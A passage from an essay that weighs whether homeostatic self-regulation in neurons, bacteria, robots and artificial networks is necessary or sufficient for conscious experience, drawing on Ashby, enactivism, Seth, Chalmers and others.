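ẍᵢ = h Σ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ

Here xᵢ is the unit's position, ẋᵢ its speed and ẍᵢ its acceleration. The number aᵢₖ is the strength of the connection from unit k to unit i, and the last term acts like friction. The constants h and j can both be 1.

Suppose two units are at rest, each at a distance of 1 from the centre. Each pulls itself inward with a strength of 1 and pushes the other outward with a strength of 0.5. The acceleration of each is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so both return to the centre. An experimenter then raises the outward push to 2. The next time something moves both units to a distance of 1, their acceleration is −1 + 2 = +1, and they move away until they pass their limits. The machine then switches to a new inward pull at random. If the new pull is 1.5, the acceleration is still +0.5, and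 the units stay outside their limits until the machine switches again. If the next pull is 3, the acceleration is −1 and the units come back. The machine keeps that setting until something else pushes a unit past its limits.

In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) presents ultrastability as a model of how an organism adapts. When essential variables go out of bounds, they change the parameters that govern behaviour, and the organism has adapted if the whole system finds a new equilibrium. An introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares these random changes to mutations in evolution.

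Random search becomes slow in large systems. If each of 20 parts has a 50% chance of getting a suitable setting, and all 20 must be right at once, the machine needs about a million attempts on average. The neurons in O'Leary and colleagues' calcium model avoid this problem because the error determines whether the cell adds or removes channels.

Ashby's homeostat is harder to dismiss than a thermostat because it can change how it responds. It still follows a fixed rule about when to change its connections, and Ashby chose the limits. But every system has some fixed rules, including neurons, whose regulatory machinery evolution shaped. If flexible regulation is sufficient for experience, then the homeostat had experiences. Few people would accept that, although they may be less sure why than they are with the thermostat.

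### Asking for more than a set point

One could exclude the thermostat by adding a requirement, such as regulating many variables. But a hotel with a separate thermostat in each of 1,000 rooms regulates 1,000 variables and seems no closer to having a mind. Chalmers thinks complexity matters only through what it allows a system to do. Life, for example, requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do. Someone who thinks experience requires complex regulation needs to give a similar explanation of why it does.

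Integration is a more promising requirement. An animal that is both cold and hungry has to weigh one need against the other, whereas the hotel's thermostats work separately. But if the hotel has too little power to heat every room, a central controller can prioritize some rooms over others. That controller is integrated in the same sense, so a defender of this reply has to specify a kind of integration that the controller lacks.

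Another requirement is that the regulator depend on what it regulates. A thermostat works just as well in a room at 10°C as in one at 20°C, but too much firing may kill a neuron, along with its regulatory machinery. This requirement is closer to what Jonas had in mind, but it is still too easy to satisfy. A computer processor slows itself down when it overheats, and if it didn't, the heat could destroy the circuits that do the regulating. Jonas would probably answer that a processor can be off for a year and start again, while an organism has to keep producing itself to exist, a difference that enactivists build on.

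A single neuron meets most of these requirements:

| Requirement | Thermostat | Homeostat | Self-cooling processor | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a variable near a set point or within limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Regulates several variables | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Changes how it regulates | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Regulates its variables jointly | No | Yes | Sometimes | Partly |
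| Depends on what it regulates | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The neuron gets a "possibly" because O'Leary and colleagues suggest that neurons regulate themselves at different rates during development and afterwards. It gets a "partly" because its different tasks share channels and pumps.

A similar objection applies to single cells. If these requirements were sufficient for experience, a crab neuron that recovers its bursts alone in a dish would probably have experience, and so might a liver cell. Most people would deny this, though less confidently than for a thermostat. A defender can accept that single cells have experience or add a requirement that only whole nervous systems meet. In the second case, the self-regulation of individual neurons is at most part of what experience requires.

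### Necessary but not sufficient

The objection doesn't work against someone who claims only that homeostasis is necessary for experience. Fire requires oxygen, even though a room can be full of oxygen and not on fire. Similarly, experience could require homeostasis even if thermostats have homeostasis without experience. A counterexample would be a system that has experience but doesn't regulate itself.

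The necessity claim could still be false even if the thermostat objection doesn't refute it. Every animal that plausibly has experience regulates itself, but so does all living tissue, including liver and skin. One would therefore expect the correlation whether experience depends on homeostasis or animals simply need homeostasis to stay alive. A defender of the claim has to explain what homeostasis contributes to experience, and at which level. Regulation of body temperature and blood sugar might matter even if firing rate homeostasis in neurons did not.

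The best-known theories that link homeostasis to consciousness are mostly about the body, and they don't imply that regulation alone is enough, so a thermostat is not a counterexample to them. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that feelings arise when a nervous system maps the state of a body that it helps to regulate, and he thinks bacteria regulate themselves without minds. Seth links experience to how the brain predicts and controls the state of the body, and his biological naturalism allows that some living systems are not conscious.

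Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, is more vulnerable to this objection. He holds that feeling arises when a system has several needs that can't be reduced to one another and must decide which matters most in an uncertain situation. A thermostat has only one "need", so it doesn't qualify. But Solms thinks an artificial system with the right organisation could have feelings. If he specifies that organisation completely, a critic can describe the simplest machine that has it and ask whether it feels anything. Solms would then have to accept that it does or add to his requirements, and the critic could repeat the question for each new version.

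## Bacteria, robots and the enactivist claim about norms

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar. Its flagella, the thin filaments that drive it, turn one way to push it straight ahead. When they turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. If the sugar concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so over time it drifts towards the source.

Enactivism is the view that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Enactivists say that sugar has value for a bacterium, whereas a warm room has none for a thermostat. Sugar has the same chemical structure whether or not a bacterium is nearby, but it is food only for something whose chemistry can use it. Its value for the bacterium is an example of intrinsic normativity, which means that things can be good or bad for a system itself, not just by the standard of a designer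 or user.

The argument relies on two properties of living cells. One is self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, meaning that the system makes its own parts. A bacterium's enzymes build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes concentrated enough to work. The other is precariousness, meaning that the system decays unless it keeps acting. A bacterium that stops taking in food soon runs out of energy to replace its parts and falls apart.

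Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn against calling this approach "autopoietic enactivism", because its main developments, including one concerning norms, extend the original theory of self-production and perhaps depart from it.

### Why staying alive is not enough

Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that self-production gives organisms purposes of their own. Di Paolo objected in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that self-production is all or nothing, so it can distinguish survival from death but not doing better from doing worse while alive.

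Suppose a bacterium dies if its energy store falls below 1 unit. One cell has 3 units and is losing half a unit a minute, so it has four minutes to live. Another has 2 units and is gaining half a unit a minute. If the only standard is whether a cell is producing itself, the two are doing equally well until one of them dies. A cell could also survive a shortage because it had large reserves, without responding to the shortage.

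Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity, which gives the norm degrees. An adaptive system can detect that it is nearing the limits of its viability and act to stay within them. It must therefore distinguish changes that bring it closer to a limit from changes that take it further away. If the cell with 3 units starts swimming because its store is falling, then a falling store is worse than a rising one by the standard of the cell's own behaviour, even though the cell is still alive.

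### Swimming by metabolism

Real bacteria may not respond to their own condition in this way. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolise and ignores some that it can. The cell responds when a chemical binds to receptors on its surface, so a useless chemical that fits a receptor can attract the cell just as food does.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews evidence that metabolism often affects chemotaxis (movement towards or away from a chemical) too. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cells from swimming towards it but not towards others. Later experiments also found that *E. coli* swims towards glycerol, which it metabolises, although Adler had found no attraction.

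They then simulated a very simple cell whose metabolism steers it directly. The cell contains a catalyst that turns an energy source and a raw material into more of the catalyst. The catalyst breaks down over time, so it disappears if supplies run out. At each step, the cell's chance of tumbling is proportional to its catalyst concentration. For example, if the chance were half the concentration, a well-fed cell with a concentration of 1.6 would tumble in 80% of steps and hardly move, while a starving cell at 0.1 would tumble in 5% and travel until it happened to reach food.

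The cells have no sensors, but their behaviour was surprisingly flexible:

- A hundred cells that started evenly spread out gathered around a source of food.
- When the researchers added a second food everywhere, the cells no longer gathered at the source, because they were well enough fed to stay where they were.
- A chemical that blocked the use of one food removed the attraction of that food only.
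- Cells moved away from a poison that blocked their metabolism, although they had no receptor for it.
- One food attracted cells only after they had picked up another substance that they needed in order to use it.

Egbert and colleagues conclude that whether a chemical attracts or repels a cell can depend on the cell's metabolism and history as well as on the chemical. This is close to what enactivists mean when they say that sugar has value for a bacterium.

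The model is a proof of concept that a chemical process can steer a cell towards what sustains the process. But it doesn't show that self-production is what gives the sugar its value. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reaction, in which the catalyst does not make more of itself, could produce much of the same behaviour. Most of the simulated cell is also not precarious. The cell uses no energy to swim, and it would keep running if it lost all its catalyst, whereas a real cell would stop and disintegrate.

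### Stability and regulation

Adaptivity requires a system to regulate itself, but biologists use "regulation" for many things. *Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes regulation from dynamic stability, in which a whole network absorbs a disturbance through the ordinary interactions of its parts.

Suppose a cell takes in 10 units of sugar a minute and uses 10% of its store each minute. The store settles at 100 units, where intake equals use. If it drops to 60, the cell uses only 6 units a minute but still takes in 10, so the store climbs back towards 100 without anything in the cell detecting the drop.

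For Bich and colleagues, regulation requires a dedicated subsystem that controls other parts of the cell but does not itself produce or maintain the cell. One of their examples is the standard mechanism of swimming in *E. coli*. When a receptor detects a relevant change outside, a phosphate group attaches to a protein called CheY. CheY then leaves the receptor, binds to the motor and reverses its rotation, which makes the cell tumble. Metabolism builds these proteins and supplies their energy, but the reversal depends on the chemical state of CheY, not on how much of it the cell makes.

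Regulation in this sense requires more than negative feedback. If the product of a reaction slows the enzyme that makes it, the loop is still part of the basic network. Bich and colleagues argue that complex cells need dedicated subsystems as well, because a disturbance that must spread through many local reactions tends to produce a slow, unspecific response.

This definition fits awkwardly with the enactivist account of value. In Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells, metabolism acts on the motor without a dedicated subsystem, so by this standard the cells are probably stable rather than regulated. The receptor pathway in *E. coli* is regulatory, but it responds to chemicals outside the cell rather than to the cell's own condition. Separating a control system from metabolism makes its response faster and more specific, but the response can then continue even when it doesn't benefit the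 cell.

A cell can avoid this trade-off by having both kinds of control. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that a simple form of either kind, used alone, failed to keep a simulated organism alive in some situations, but that a simple switch between the two was enough to combine them effectively. *E. coli* appears to have both kinds of control.

Neurons probably have both stability and regulation. When a neuron uses ATP, the leftover ADP speeds up ATP production, which is a form of stability. Synaptic scaling is a better candidate for regulation, because in the standard account CaMKIV controls it without building the synapses itself. If each synapse instead compensates for its own lost input, as Fong and colleagues propose, it is less clear that a dedicated subsystem is responsible.

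### Does a neuron have norms of its own?

A neuron meets the criterion of self-production about as well as a bacterium does. It makes its own proteins and keeps replacing its channels and receptors. It doesn't divide, but a system can produce its own parts without reproducing. Neurons are also precarious, because without a constant supply of energy their ion pumps stop and the cells die.

It is less clear that homeostatic plasticity makes a neuron adaptive. A fall in firing from 5 to 2.5 Hz doesn't bring a neuron close to death, and cultured neurons survive for days without spiking, so returning to a set point differs from staying within the limits of viability. The two may coincide when a neuron fires so much that it could die. The potassium channels that quiet a neuron when its ATP is low are a clearer case of adaptivity. The fly's sleep neurons are another possible case, because they respond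 to chemical damage in their own membranes.

Neurons also depend heavily on other cells. Glia remove used transmitter and excess potassium, blood brings glucose and oxygen, and the rest of the body keeps the temperature and salt concentration steady. A bacterium depends on its surroundings too, but unlike a neuron, it can swim somewhere better. Active neurons do, however, bring themselves more fuel by causing nearby blood vessels to widen. Even the crab neurons that recovered alone in a dish needed researchers to supply the right fluid.

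This dependence doesn't rule out norms. Moreno argues that biological autonomy has too often meant self-sufficiency, and that it is compatible with collaboration and symbiosis. He seems right, since hardly any organism is self-sufficient. Even humans cannot make several of the amino acids they need. But if autonomous systems can depend on one another this closely, it is harder to say which of them has the norms. Bechtel and Bich raise a related problem for theories that treat organisms as acting to maintain themselves. Such theories have to explain what the organism that performs those actions is.

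The most informative cases are those in which the neuron and the animal need different things. Developing animals make more neurons than they keep, and many of the surplus cells use their own enzymes to kill themselves when they receive too little of certain growth factors. This is normal development for the animal, though it is the worst possible outcome for the neuron's survival. It doesn't follow that neurons have no norms of their own, because some bacteria also kill themselves when a virus infects them, which protects their neighbours.

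A neuron may therefore have some norms of its own, but they probably concern energy and damage more than firing rate. The fly larva's motor neurons moved away from their usual activity when the muscle needed more input, so their firing served the animal. Ordinary repair is better evidence than homeostatic plasticity that things can be good or bad for a neuron.

### A robot that adapted to inverted vision

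People who wear glasses that swap left and right turn the wrong way at first, but they can learn to move normally again. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo tested whether homeostasis inside an artificial network could produce a similar recovery.

Di Paolo simulated robots that steered towards lights. Whenever the activity of a unit in a robot's network left a set range, the unit's connections changed until the activity returned to that range. He used artificial evolution to select robots that approached a series of lights and kept their units within range. Ashby's homeostat worked similarly, but it changed its connections at random.

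He then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, so they could no longer find the lights. In most cases this also pushed units out of their range, and their connections changed. After a long period of failure, the robots began to approach the lights again. They also adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors, although they had not been evolved to handle any of these disruptions.

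A unit has no information about whether the robot is approaching a light, so the method works only if failing to find lights also pushes units out of range. Selecting for both abilities makes a link between them more likely but doesn't guarantee it. As in Stolting and Beer's crab circuits, the wrong behaviour may still meet the regulator's targets.

Someone who has adapted to inverted vision may need to switch between the old and new ways of moving. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) uses a related model to investigate whether a loss of homeostasis could be a general mechanism for such switching.

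Later enactivists, including Di Paolo, criticised the robots because the designer had chosen the range of activity, arguing that leaving it was bad by the designer's standard and not the robot's. They are right about the robot, but the designer's choice may not be the main problem. If chemists built a working bacterium from scratch, sugar would be as good for it as for a natural one. The more important difference is that the robot isn't harmed when its units leave their range. It could fail for a long time and then recover undamaged, whereas an animal that went without food for long enough would die.

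Connecting the range to a real danger would partly answer the criticism. For example, a robot's units could leave their range when its battery was nearly empty. But the robot would still not be precarious in the enactivist sense, because it could start again after its battery ran out, like a processor that has been switched off. To be precarious, it would have to rebuild its own parts as they decayed.

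### Does persistence make anything good?

Someone could accept that sugar helps a bacterium persist and still deny that this makes sugar good. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, and a draught can put it out. Few people would say that draughts are bad for the flame in any sense that matters. Enactivists can answer that a flame doesn't make all its own parts or detect that it is about to go out. But it's not clear why having these abilities should turn a condition for persisting into a standard that something ought to meet.

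Enactivists could say that "good" here means only "good for the system". In this sense, food is good for a cancer cell, even though the patient would be better off if the cell starved. This makes the claim easier to accept but also weaker, because "sugar is good for the bacterium" may then mean little more than "sugar helps the bacterium persist", which nobody denies. Enactivists can add, at most, that this standard would exist even if nobody were there to apply it. That distinguishes a bacterium from a thermostat, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to care about the bacterium.

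Survival is also too narrow a norm to account for everything that organisms do. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, so spawning is a failure if the only standard is the individual's survival. An enactivist who wants to call it a success has to add a norm that comes from reproduction.

Barrett argues that enactive accounts leave the nature of value ambiguous. The original theory was proscriptive: it ruled out what an organism could not survive but did not rank the remaining possibilities. When Weber and Varela introduced purposes, it became unclear whether they were still working within that framework. Barrett thinks adaptivity clarifies how self-production relates to an organism's responses to the world, but does not remove the ambiguity. For example, adaptivity makes a falling energy store worse than a rising one when death is near, but if two cells are safe, it gives no reason to think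 either is doing better.

### From norms to experience

Even if enactivists are right about norms, having norms is not enough for having experiences. Norms might help explain why some experiences, such as pain, feel bad, since a system for which nothing could be bad would seem to have no use for pain. But many things that are bad for a person don't feel like anything. Osteoporosis, for example, can weaken someone's bones for years before they notice it.

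General anaesthesia is a harder case for the view that self-production and adaptivity are enough for experience. A deeply anaesthetised patient usually has no experience, yet the patient's body is still precarious and keeps making its own parts. Its cells still respond to shortages of energy, its neurons still replace their channels, and a lack of oxygen would be as bad for the patient as it was before the anaesthetic.

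An enactivist could reply that experience depends on the norms of a whole animal dealing with its surroundings, and that anaesthesia interrupts those dealings. This is plausible, but it means the norms of individual cells are not enough for experience. It also leaves open whether something that dealt with the world in the same way, but did not make its own parts, would have experience.

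## Would homeostatic terms reproduce what matters for experience?

Programmers can add a homeostatic term to an artificial network, a line of code that pushes some quantity towards a target. Whether this reproduces anything that matters for experience depends on which parts of a neuron's self-regulation matter, because the code copies some parts exactly and leaves others out.

### A ladder from statistics to living cells

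The biological and artificial cases can be arranged on a ladder with four rungs:

1. A rescaled statistic: a formula adjusts a number, such as the spread of a layer's activity, without feeding back an error.
2. A controlled variable: the system measures a quantity and acts to return it to a set point or range.
3. A variable whose loss impairs the system's own working: if regulation fails, the system works badly or breaks, perhaps along with its regulator.
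4. Physical self-production: the system makes and replaces the parts that do the regulating.

The table sorts processes, not whole systems, because a single neuron has processes on several rungs.

| Rung | Living cases | Artificial cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled statistic | Divisive normalization | Layer, RMS and batch normalization |
| Controlled variable | Synaptic scaling, retuned channels in crab neurons, recovery of firing rates in rats and in cultures with altered mitochondria, probably the correction of firing during sleep and the raised gain behind some phantom sounds | Thermostat, Ashby's homeostat, adaptive thresholds, activity penalties, expert biases, the biases in the hallucinating network, Di Paolo's robots |
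| Variable whose loss impairs the system | Energy balance in the fly's sleep neurons, a bacterium's energy store, firing high enough to kill a neuron | Self-cooling processor |
| Physical self-production | Protein replacement in neurons, bacteria and liver cells | None, though some models simulate it |

Firing rate homeostasis falls between two rungs, because runaway firing endangers a neuron but a moderate fall in firing does not.

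Software can fully reach the first two rungs, since a number that returns to its target inside a computer really has returned to its target. Software can simulate the top rung without reaching it. O'Leary and colleagues' model, for example, includes the making and loss of ion channels, but the computer running it makes no channels. Robots that need energy and intact bodies fall between these extremes. Seth allows that they could have real homeostasis, although they would not produce themselves.

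### A network that can lose its ability to learn

Some researchers have tried to build machines on the third rung. Man and Damasio's (2019) *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* proposes machines whose overriding goal is to preserve themselves, and suggests that such a machine might evaluate its behaviour in a way akin to feeling. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports the stronger claim that a robot able to sense danger to its own existence would have to develop feelings. But Man and Damasio propose "equivalents to feeling", which could guide behaviour as feelings do without the robot feeling anything.

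In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven then built a network whose input affects its parameters. It classifies images of handwritten digits, and each digit can change the network's learning rate, which sets how much a training step alters the weights. Digits 5 to 9 raise the rate, and digits 0 to 4 lower it.

The learning rate starts at 0.005. After every 100 images, the network can "ingest" or reject the current digit. Suppose the digit is a 7, and ingesting it would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program trains one copy of the network on the last 100 images at 0.0055 and another at 0.005. If the first copy gets 82 images right and the second gets 79, the network ingests the digit and its rate goes up. If the first copy does no better, the network rejects the digit and the rate stays the same.

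During training, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that images of 0 might be labeled "nine" and images of 9 "zero". Without swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. With up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data, the homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. A network whose learning rate changed at random performed badly and unpredictably.

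When calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the homeostatic network had the best average accuracy. It raised its learning rate when swaps became frequent but tended not to lower it when they stopped. The rule searches for a learning rate that works better than the current one and has no set point, so it is not homeostasis in the usual sense.

The network is also less vulnerable than Man and colleagues suggest. They write that misidentifying a digit can lead the network to mispredict the digit's effect, but in their published pseudocode the network's guess determines the effect. If it mistakes a 7 for a 1, the program offers it a lower learning rate, as it would for a 1. Ten steps down would take the rate from 0.005 to zero. Even then, the network could still classify images and a later digit could raise the rate again, whereas a neuron that runs out of ATP cannot recover.

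Man and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Di Paolo's robots, for regulating arbitrary values that had no necessary link to the outside world. Their own network avoids part of this criticism because its learning rate affects how well the network performs. But they chose which digits raise the rate and wrote the rule that favours accuracy.

The experiment also lacks a control to show whether having needs helps the network. This could be an ordinary network that tries slightly higher and lower learning rates every 100 images, without any digit having an effect on it. If it did as well, the benefit would come from testing learning rates, not from being vulnerable. The researchers used only two simple sets of images and did not compare their method with Adam, the standard training method that adjusts its own step sizes. Even if having needs did improve accuracy, that would not be evidence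 that the network feels anything.

### The functionalist case for a hidden variable

A functionalist can say that what matters about a neuron's energy state is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what effects it has. A hidden variable, stored as a number for each unit, could play the same role.

Suppose a unit's energy number rises by 0.1 at every step and drops by 0.3 whenever the unit fires. If the number goes above 0.9, the unit fires even without input. With no input, a number that starts at 0.7 climbs to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, then returns to 0.7 when the unit fires. The unit fires every third step because of its own "surplus", much like a neuron producing metabolic spikes, which use up surplus energy before it can damage the cell.

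So far the number represents only the effect of surplus energy on firing, not the damage it causes. A programmer could add a rule that deletes any unit whose number stays above 0.9 for 100 steps. Firing would then keep the unit in the network, which would put it on the third rung within the program. For the functionalist, the program would then have copied everything important.

Homeostatic plasticity gives this view some support. Crab circuits produce nearly the same rhythm with very different amounts of each ion channel, so the rhythm doesn't depend on one exact physical makeup. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), points out that living systems keep their functions steady while their parts change constantly. This suggests that the relevant pattern may exist above the level of single cells. Still, crab circuits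 all use ion channels in living membranes, so they differ from one another much less than cells differ from silicon.

Functionalism doesn't have to be computational either. The critique *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that many causal roles don't depend on a particular material and aren't computations. To have experience, a physical machine might need real feedback and energy use, but not proteins.

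Evidence against functionalism is hard to obtain, because anyone who reports a change in experience has also changed in functional organisation. The best evidence would probably be indirect. If some chemical property of neurons predicted reports of experience better than any measure of their signalling, and kept doing so when signalling was nearly the same, functionalists would need to explain why.

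### Seth's argument from metabolism

Seth uses metabolic spikes to argue that a neuron's spiking can't be separated from its metabolism. He treats Chintaluri and Vogels' hypothesis about these spikes as an established finding, although the best evidence so far comes from sleep neurons in flies.

In his commentary, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that Seth's case needs a feature that only living systems can have and that is necessary for consciousness. Even if metabolic spikes are common, their timing fails the first requirement, since a hidden variable can reproduce it. Protecting a real cell from real chemical damage may be unique to living things, but nobody has shown that experience requires it.

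David Reichert, who worked on the network that hallucinated digits, presses the second point in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* (2025). He grants that brains differ from computers in many ways but asks why those differences should matter for consciousness, in particular the fact that animals are made of cells that regenerate.

Seth argues that the brain's predictions regulate the body to keep it alive, and that this need to stay alive extends down to single cells. He links the two levels through the free energy principle, a disputed theory that living things persist by minimising a measure related to surprise. In his view, emotional experiences feel good or bad because they help control the body. This offers a reason why regulation might shape experience, but doesn't yet explain why a cell's regulation must be metabolic.

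Godfrey-Smith (2025), a fellow biological naturalist, doubts that this is the right link. His paper *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* describes a male funnel-web spider that could stay safely in its den for years. Its internal conditions would be fine and it would meet few surprises, but it would never mate. If animals often have to risk their stability to achieve something, steady internal conditions can't explain everything their actions are for.

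Kleiner sees a dilemma for theories of this kind. If their proponents name a definite property of life, engineers may soon build it into machines that nobody would otherwise call alive. If they avoid this by always choosing whatever machines still lack, they are only filling gaps. He suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures the organisation that makes an organism capable of an experience such as pain. One successful description would refute that claim, but failing to find one would not confirm it, since there could always be other descriptions to try.

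The metabolic-spike argument is easier to test. Researchers could try to remove metabolic spikes from an animal's cortex with alternative oxidase, which drains surplus electrons. If the usual signs of consciousness remained, those spikes would not be necessary for consciousness. The argument's example would also fail if neurons with an energy surplus did not fire more.

Good evidence of consciousness in a system that was in no relevant sense alive would count strongly against Seth's wider view. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on his article, argues that convincing limits on the substrates of consciousness are very unlikely because there are so many possible bodies and materials. This is a reason for caution about Seth's view, but not evidence that any particular machine is conscious.

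### What would a computer have to lack?

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates two versions of biological naturalism. On the first, computers can't be conscious because they can't match some ability or broad organisation that consciousness requires. On the second, they might match all of that and still not be conscious because they lack the right low-level processes.

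Neuronal homeostasis gives little support to the first version, because artificial networks can already keep activity in range, adapt after damage and change how fast they learn. A defender would have to find an ability that needs living cells. If frogs are conscious, for example, the defender has to claim that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's abilities, and a machine that did would refute this version.

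Seth's strongest position is closer to the second version. Schwitzgebel objects that it makes consciousness oddly irrelevant to psychology, because two creatures could learn, cooperate and describe themselves equally well even if only one were conscious. He also argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with bodies made of many different materials, and that it would be suspicious if only creatures made like us were conscious. Seth can accept conscious aliens, since he does not think life has to be based on carbon. But he still has to explain why their differences from us matter less than a computer's.

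### Replacing neurons that spike to protect themselves

In a well-known thought experiment about whether the brain's material matters for experience, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon cells that respond to every input exactly as the originals would. At the end, the person has a silicon brain but behaves as before.

A chip that copied only a neuron's present response to its synapses would soon behave differently from the neuron. If its drive fell permanently, for example, its firing rate would never recover. Cao suggests counting a unit's internal changes among its outputs, because they alter its later responses. The chip therefore also needs the equation for the gain.

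A chip that replaces a neuron would also have to reproduce its metabolic spikes. Suppose the neuron fires 20 spikes in a minute because of its input and 4 because of surplus energy. A chip that responded only to synaptic input would leave out the 4, and neighbouring cells might then behave differently. To include them, the chip would have to track the energy surplus that a living cell would have in its place, which depends on the glucose and oxygen in the blood. With the right sensors and equations, it could fire all 24 spikes on time.

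The 4 extra spikes would still affect other cells, but they would protect nothing, because the chip has no mitochondria. If a brain made of such chips had normal experiences, the protection would not be necessary for experience.

Chalmers argues that it would have normal experiences. Suppose when half the neurons have been replaced with silicon chips, a red apple gives the person only a faint experience of pink. The person still calls the apple bright red, because the chips preserve everything that affects speech and thought. Someone attentive and otherwise rational would then be badly wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers finds implausible.

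The argument does not assume that if one replacement makes no difference, a million can't either, although Seth partly presents it that way. Seth also reports Ned Block's objection that it begs the question, because someone who thinks the material matters will expect experience to change. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* replies that the argument depends on which description of the case is more plausible and doesn't assume its conclusion. It adds that Block has since changed his mind. Still, intuitions about such a strange patient are weak evidence.

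Cao and Godfrey-Smith make the better objection that such chips may be impossible to build. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in a vast number of places. ATP is a signal between cells as well as a fuel. Cao points out that simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power. If replacements behave even slightly differently from neurons, the person's behaviour may change, and there is less reason to think that experience stays the same.

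This objection doesn't contradict Chalmers' conclusion, which is only that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Cao says her argument is compatible with his conclusion. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, Godfrey-Smith also denies, in a March 2026 article, that two systems doing exactly the same things inside and out could differ in consciousness. The remaining disagreement is about how much detail has to be the same and whether silicon can reproduce it.

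In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith tried to explain experience through metabolism. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that he fails, largely because of the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. *Minds, machines, and molecules* accepts Godfrey-Smith's criteria of scale, context and randomness for the sake of argument, and claims that some molecular machines already meet them. If so, the criteria exclude ordinary computers but not all machines.

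If silicon cells worked in a living circuit for weeks and responded normally to changes in activity, energy and sleep, that would count strongly against Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's doubts. But we would still learn little about a language model with a homeostatic term, because the replacement argument is about systems that duplicate a brain's organisation in detail, and adding a set point to a very different network doesn't produce a duplicate.

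### Part of experience or a condition for it?

Homeostasis might enable experience without being part of it. It might keep neurons working, while experience depends only on what those neurons do. Similarly, a television needs a steady supply of electricity, but a viewer can understand the picture without knowing anything about the power station.

Seth thinks it is short-sighted to treat the brain's biology as "simply an enabling condition for the right kind of computation". Brains have no sharp division like the one between software and hardware, and metabolism, signalling and physical structure constantly affect one another. This interaction makes the division harder to draw, but it doesn't show that everything on both sides is part of experience. A runner's heartbeat, for example, is not part of the runner's stride, even though the heart and legs constantly affect each other.

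*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes several commentators who make a related objection. Fleming and Shea ask whether the properties Seth lists are present only when consciousness is, and Matthias Michel notes that bodies also regulate themselves during dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. These cases don't show that self-regulation is only an enabling condition for consciousness. It could be an ingredient of consciousness and also occur without it, just as flour is an ingredient of bread but is also found in wallpaper paste.

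A better test would briefly stop a homeostatic process without changing the neurons' firing or connections. If experience continued normally, the process would not be part of experience, but if experience changed at once, the enabling view would be wrong about that process. Nobody can yet do this cleanly, and a person could only report a change in experience if the change also affected the firing of some neurons.

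### Slow processes and brief experiences

Timing gives a stronger reason to exclude some processes. A person can see a flash and know within a second that they saw it, but synaptic scaling takes hours. At the average rate in Fong and colleagues' silenced cultures, miniature currents would grow by about 0.0005% in one second. Such a small change seems unlikely to be part of what makes someone see the flash.

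If scaling has doubled the gain over the past few days, neurons respond differently to the flash. But a network with the same gain and no regulation would respond the same way for that second. Slow homeostasis can therefore shape an experience, as it may in phantom perception, without having to be active during it.

A defender could reply that what matters is the neuron's ability to correct its activity, which it has at every moment, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing is breaking it. But the defender would then have to explain why a flash now would look different, or like nothing at all, to a brain that had temporarily lost the ability to make corrections that would only affect its firing tomorrow.

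The same argument applies to much of physical self-production. If a neuron's ion channels last two days on average, the cell replaces only about one in 170,000 of them each second. Enactivists could answer that intrinsic normativity belongs to an organism over its whole life. If they are right, something else has to explain why experience can disappear and return within seconds.

Some regulatory processes are fast enough to escape the argument:

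- Divisive normalization adjusts responses almost immediately, and Cao notes that self-modification can also matter for adaptation at short timescales.
- Ion pumps and ATP production restore a neuron's condition after spikes.
- Channels that respond to ATP can change a neuron's excitability quickly, and metabolic spikes would also act quickly if they exist.

Divisive normalization is easy to reproduce in an artificial network, but it is on the lowest rung of the ladder. The other processes depend on metabolism, so they fit Seth's position better than synaptic scaling does. They are fast enough that they could be part of experience, but they may only support it, as a television's power supply supports the picture without being part of it.

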